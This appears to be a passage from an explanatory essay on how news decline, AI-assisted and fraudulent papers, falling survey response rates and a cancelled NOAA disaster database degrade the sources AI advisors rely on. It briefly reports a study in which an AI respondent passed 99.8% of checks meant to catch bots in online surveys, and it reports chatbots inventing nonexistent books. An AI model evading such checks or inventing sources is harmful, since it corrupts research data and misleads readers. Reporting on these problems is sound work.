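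The $600 million in that headline comes from Press Forward, an American charity that has raised money for local journalism since 2023. Its Chicago chapter collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for immigration reporting and divided it among 12 outlets, including some that serve Latino and Chinese communities. The outlets were able to add reporters just before the federal government began a large immigration operation in the city. In southern Illinois, a $100,000 grant is helping start a newsroom that will employ students and freelancers. Philanthropy can pay for reporters where important things are happening, but so far it hasn't been enough to stop the overall decline.

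### Articles written by machines

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that about 9% of new American newspaper articles are partly or fully machine-written. They ran a detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Machine writing was more common at small local papers and in articles on subjects such as the weather. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure of AI use in only five.

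A program can write an accurate weather forecast from official data, but an article whose facts nobody has checked is a danger. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed an AI-generated summer reading list that included books that don't exist. An AI advisor that trusted established newspapers would have had good reason to accept those books as real. El Louadi describes how American libraries received requests for books that chatbots had invented.

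Propaganda sites can produce huge numbers of such articles. Gorchinskaya cites an estimate that one network of fake news sites publishes 3 million articles a year, compared with about 2 million from Reuters, though nobody knows how many people read the network's articles.

AI is one of several causes of the decline in news, and a recent one. It had little to do with most of the job losses, but it is now taking readers from publishers who were already short of money. When the last local reporter leaves, an AI advisor loses access to new local facts. Its user probably won't notice until she asks about something she learned elsewhere, such as a factory closure her neighbour mentioned.

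### More papers than anyone can check

Scientists have also taken up AI writing tools quickly. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched more than 15 million abstracts for words such as "delves" that became far more common after ChatGPT's release than earlier trends predicted. They estimate that scientists used language models to help write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The true share may be higher, because text written with a model can contain none of these words.

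Many of these authors may only have wanted help with their English, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the science is unreliable. It would be more worrying if people were now writing papers without doing much new work.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers' output before and after they seemed to start using such models. Afterward, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a server for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. On two other servers, the increase was more than half. Papers with complex writing used to be more likely to be accepted by a journal later, but among papers written with AI help, they were less likely to be. An editor or an AI advisor can therefore no longer treat polished prose as evidence of careful work.

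Papers based on NHANES, an American health survey whose data anyone can download, show how research output can grow without adding much knowledge. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found 341 papers that each linked a single factor to a single health condition. Researchers published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, contributed to the increase, though they couldn't prove it.

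Such papers are prone to false findings because the survey measures so many things. If someone tests 200 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about ten will appear linked to it at the usual 5% threshold. Publishing those ten in separate papers hides the other 190 tests. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 of the papers about depression, only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant.

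Preprint servers and journals have begun to restrict what they accept. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them, because it was getting too many that were little more than annotated lists of references. Some publishers have tightened their rules for papers based on open health data. These measures reduce the number of weak papers but also make publishing harder for honest researchers without the backing of an established journal.

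### Invented references and retracted findings

References to things that don't exist are older than computers. In 1887 a Czech doctor, Jaroslav Hlava, published an article on dysentery, and a German journal mistook its title, *O úplavici*, for the author's name. As El Louadi recounts, medical writers cited the imaginary Dr O. Uplavici for 50 years, until a researcher discovered the mistake in 1938.

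Language models can make such mistakes far more often. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, checked 4,841 papers that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had accepted. It reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them, roughly 1%. Each paper had already passed several reviewers. An invented reference suggests that the authors hadn't read everything they cited, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

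An advisor can fairly easily check whether a cited paper exists. It is much harder to detect that a real paper describes an experiment nobody did. El Louadi mentions an article that a journal retracted 19 years after publication, when its author admitted he had never conducted the study. A model trained before the retraction would have had nothing in its training data to show that the study was fabricated.

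Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, and El Louadi lists several large batches since then. The publisher Sage retracted over 450 at once in August 2024 and about 400 more the following February. But most of the 2023 retractions came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers accepted through manipulated peer review. Hindawi had published most of them before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the main cause of the record.

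The number of retractions also depends on how hard people look for bad papers. If journals hired more investigators, retractions would rise even as the literature became more reliable. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson et al., 2025) measures the growth of fraud more directly. It found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every year and a half, while the number of all papers doubled about every 15 years. If mills produced 1% of new papers today and both trends continued, they would produce about 12% in six years. The growth began well before ChatGPT, though language models now make each fake easier to write.

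AI can also help find mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated figures, in published machine-learning papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most of the mistakes were minor, and authors who ran such a checker before submitting could fix them quickly.

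The checker works from the text alone, so it can find a total that doesn't match its table but can't establish whether the patients existed. That would require inspecting the hospital's files or running another trial. AI tools will probably make papers more internally consistent, whether or not the underlying data are genuine.

Across science, AI is one cause of the increase in papers and one of several causes of fraud, which pressure to publish was already driving. Someone who asks an advisor how insulin works would see no difference in the answer for years, because thousands of older papers and textbooks agree. Someone who asks whether a particular vitamin prevents depression could get a worse answer today, because a few formulaic papers may be most of what a search finds. An advisor can reduce the damage by checking each paper against Retraction Watch's database, but this catches only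 papers that journals have already withdrawn.

### Surveys that fewer people answer

Governments get much of their information about jobs, incomes and health from surveys, and fewer people now answer them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the response rate for the survey behind the US unemployment rate fell from about 90% in 2013 to under 70% in 2025. In Britain, the response rate for the equivalent survey dropped to about 17% in 2023. The Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates that October and relied on other data until the following February.

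A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Otherwise, before any correction, the error is

error = (1 − response rate) × (difference between the two groups)

Suppose 4% of the people who answer a survey are unemployed, compared with 6% of those who don't. The survey reports 4% whatever the response rate, but the true figure is 4.2% if 90% of people respond and about 4.6% if 68% do. Statisticians can correct part of the error by giving more weight to groups who answer less, such as young men, but not the part that comes from differences they have no other data on.

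AI didn't cause the decline in survey response rates, which began long before chatbots as people stopped answering unknown callers and grew less willing to give strangers personal information. But AI could become a problem for surveys that anyone can join online. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive people and bots. Official surveys are safer because statisticians choose which addresses to contact.

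Political and budget decisions have damaged American records more than AI has. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo and cut its sample elsewhere by about 15% on average. That September, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its annual report on how many households struggle to afford food. The government shutdown then left a gap in the October price data, and a second, much shorter shutdown delayed the jobs report again in February 2026.

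### A disaster database that changed hands

For years the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, kept a list of every weather disaster that had cost the country at least $1 billion, adjusted for inflation. The list included 403 disasters from 1980 to 2024, which together cost more than $2.9 trillion. Insurers, journalists and local planners used it to see how losses were changing.

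The agency's staff estimated the cost of a storm by combining insurers' claims with federal records on flood and crop insurance, then adding an allowance for uninsured damage. Some of the insurance data were private, so an outsider couldn't repeat the calculation from public documents alone.

In May 2025 NOAA announced that it would stop updating the list, citing changed priorities and staffing. If someone had asked an advisor that summer about the year's most expensive disasters, it would still have found an authoritative government table, but the table ended in 2024. The advisor could have collected cost estimates for the January wildfires in Los Angeles from insurers and news reports, but these used different methods, so it couldn't have compared them reliably with the figures for earlier disasters.

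Climate Central, a non-profit research group, then hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the project at NOAA. In October the group published an updated version using the same methods. It lists 14 billion-dollar disasters in the first half of 2025, which caused a total of $101.4 billion in damage, more than half of it from the Los Angeles fires.

Users therefore lost about five months, and anyone can read the new version for free. This case is encouraging for people who expect private money to rescue public records. But the rescue required an experienced scientist to be available, and insurers and federal agencies to have kept recording their claims. Climate Central also depends on donors, who may lose interest in a table that takes years of steady work to maintain.

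A cancelled dataset starts to affect an advisor's answers once the next figure is due, and a careful advisor can tell its user that the series has ended. A falling survey response rate is harder to spot because the agency still publishes a figure on schedule. The advisor may quote that figure to one decimal place, as it did when nearly everyone responded, unless it also checks how many people took part.
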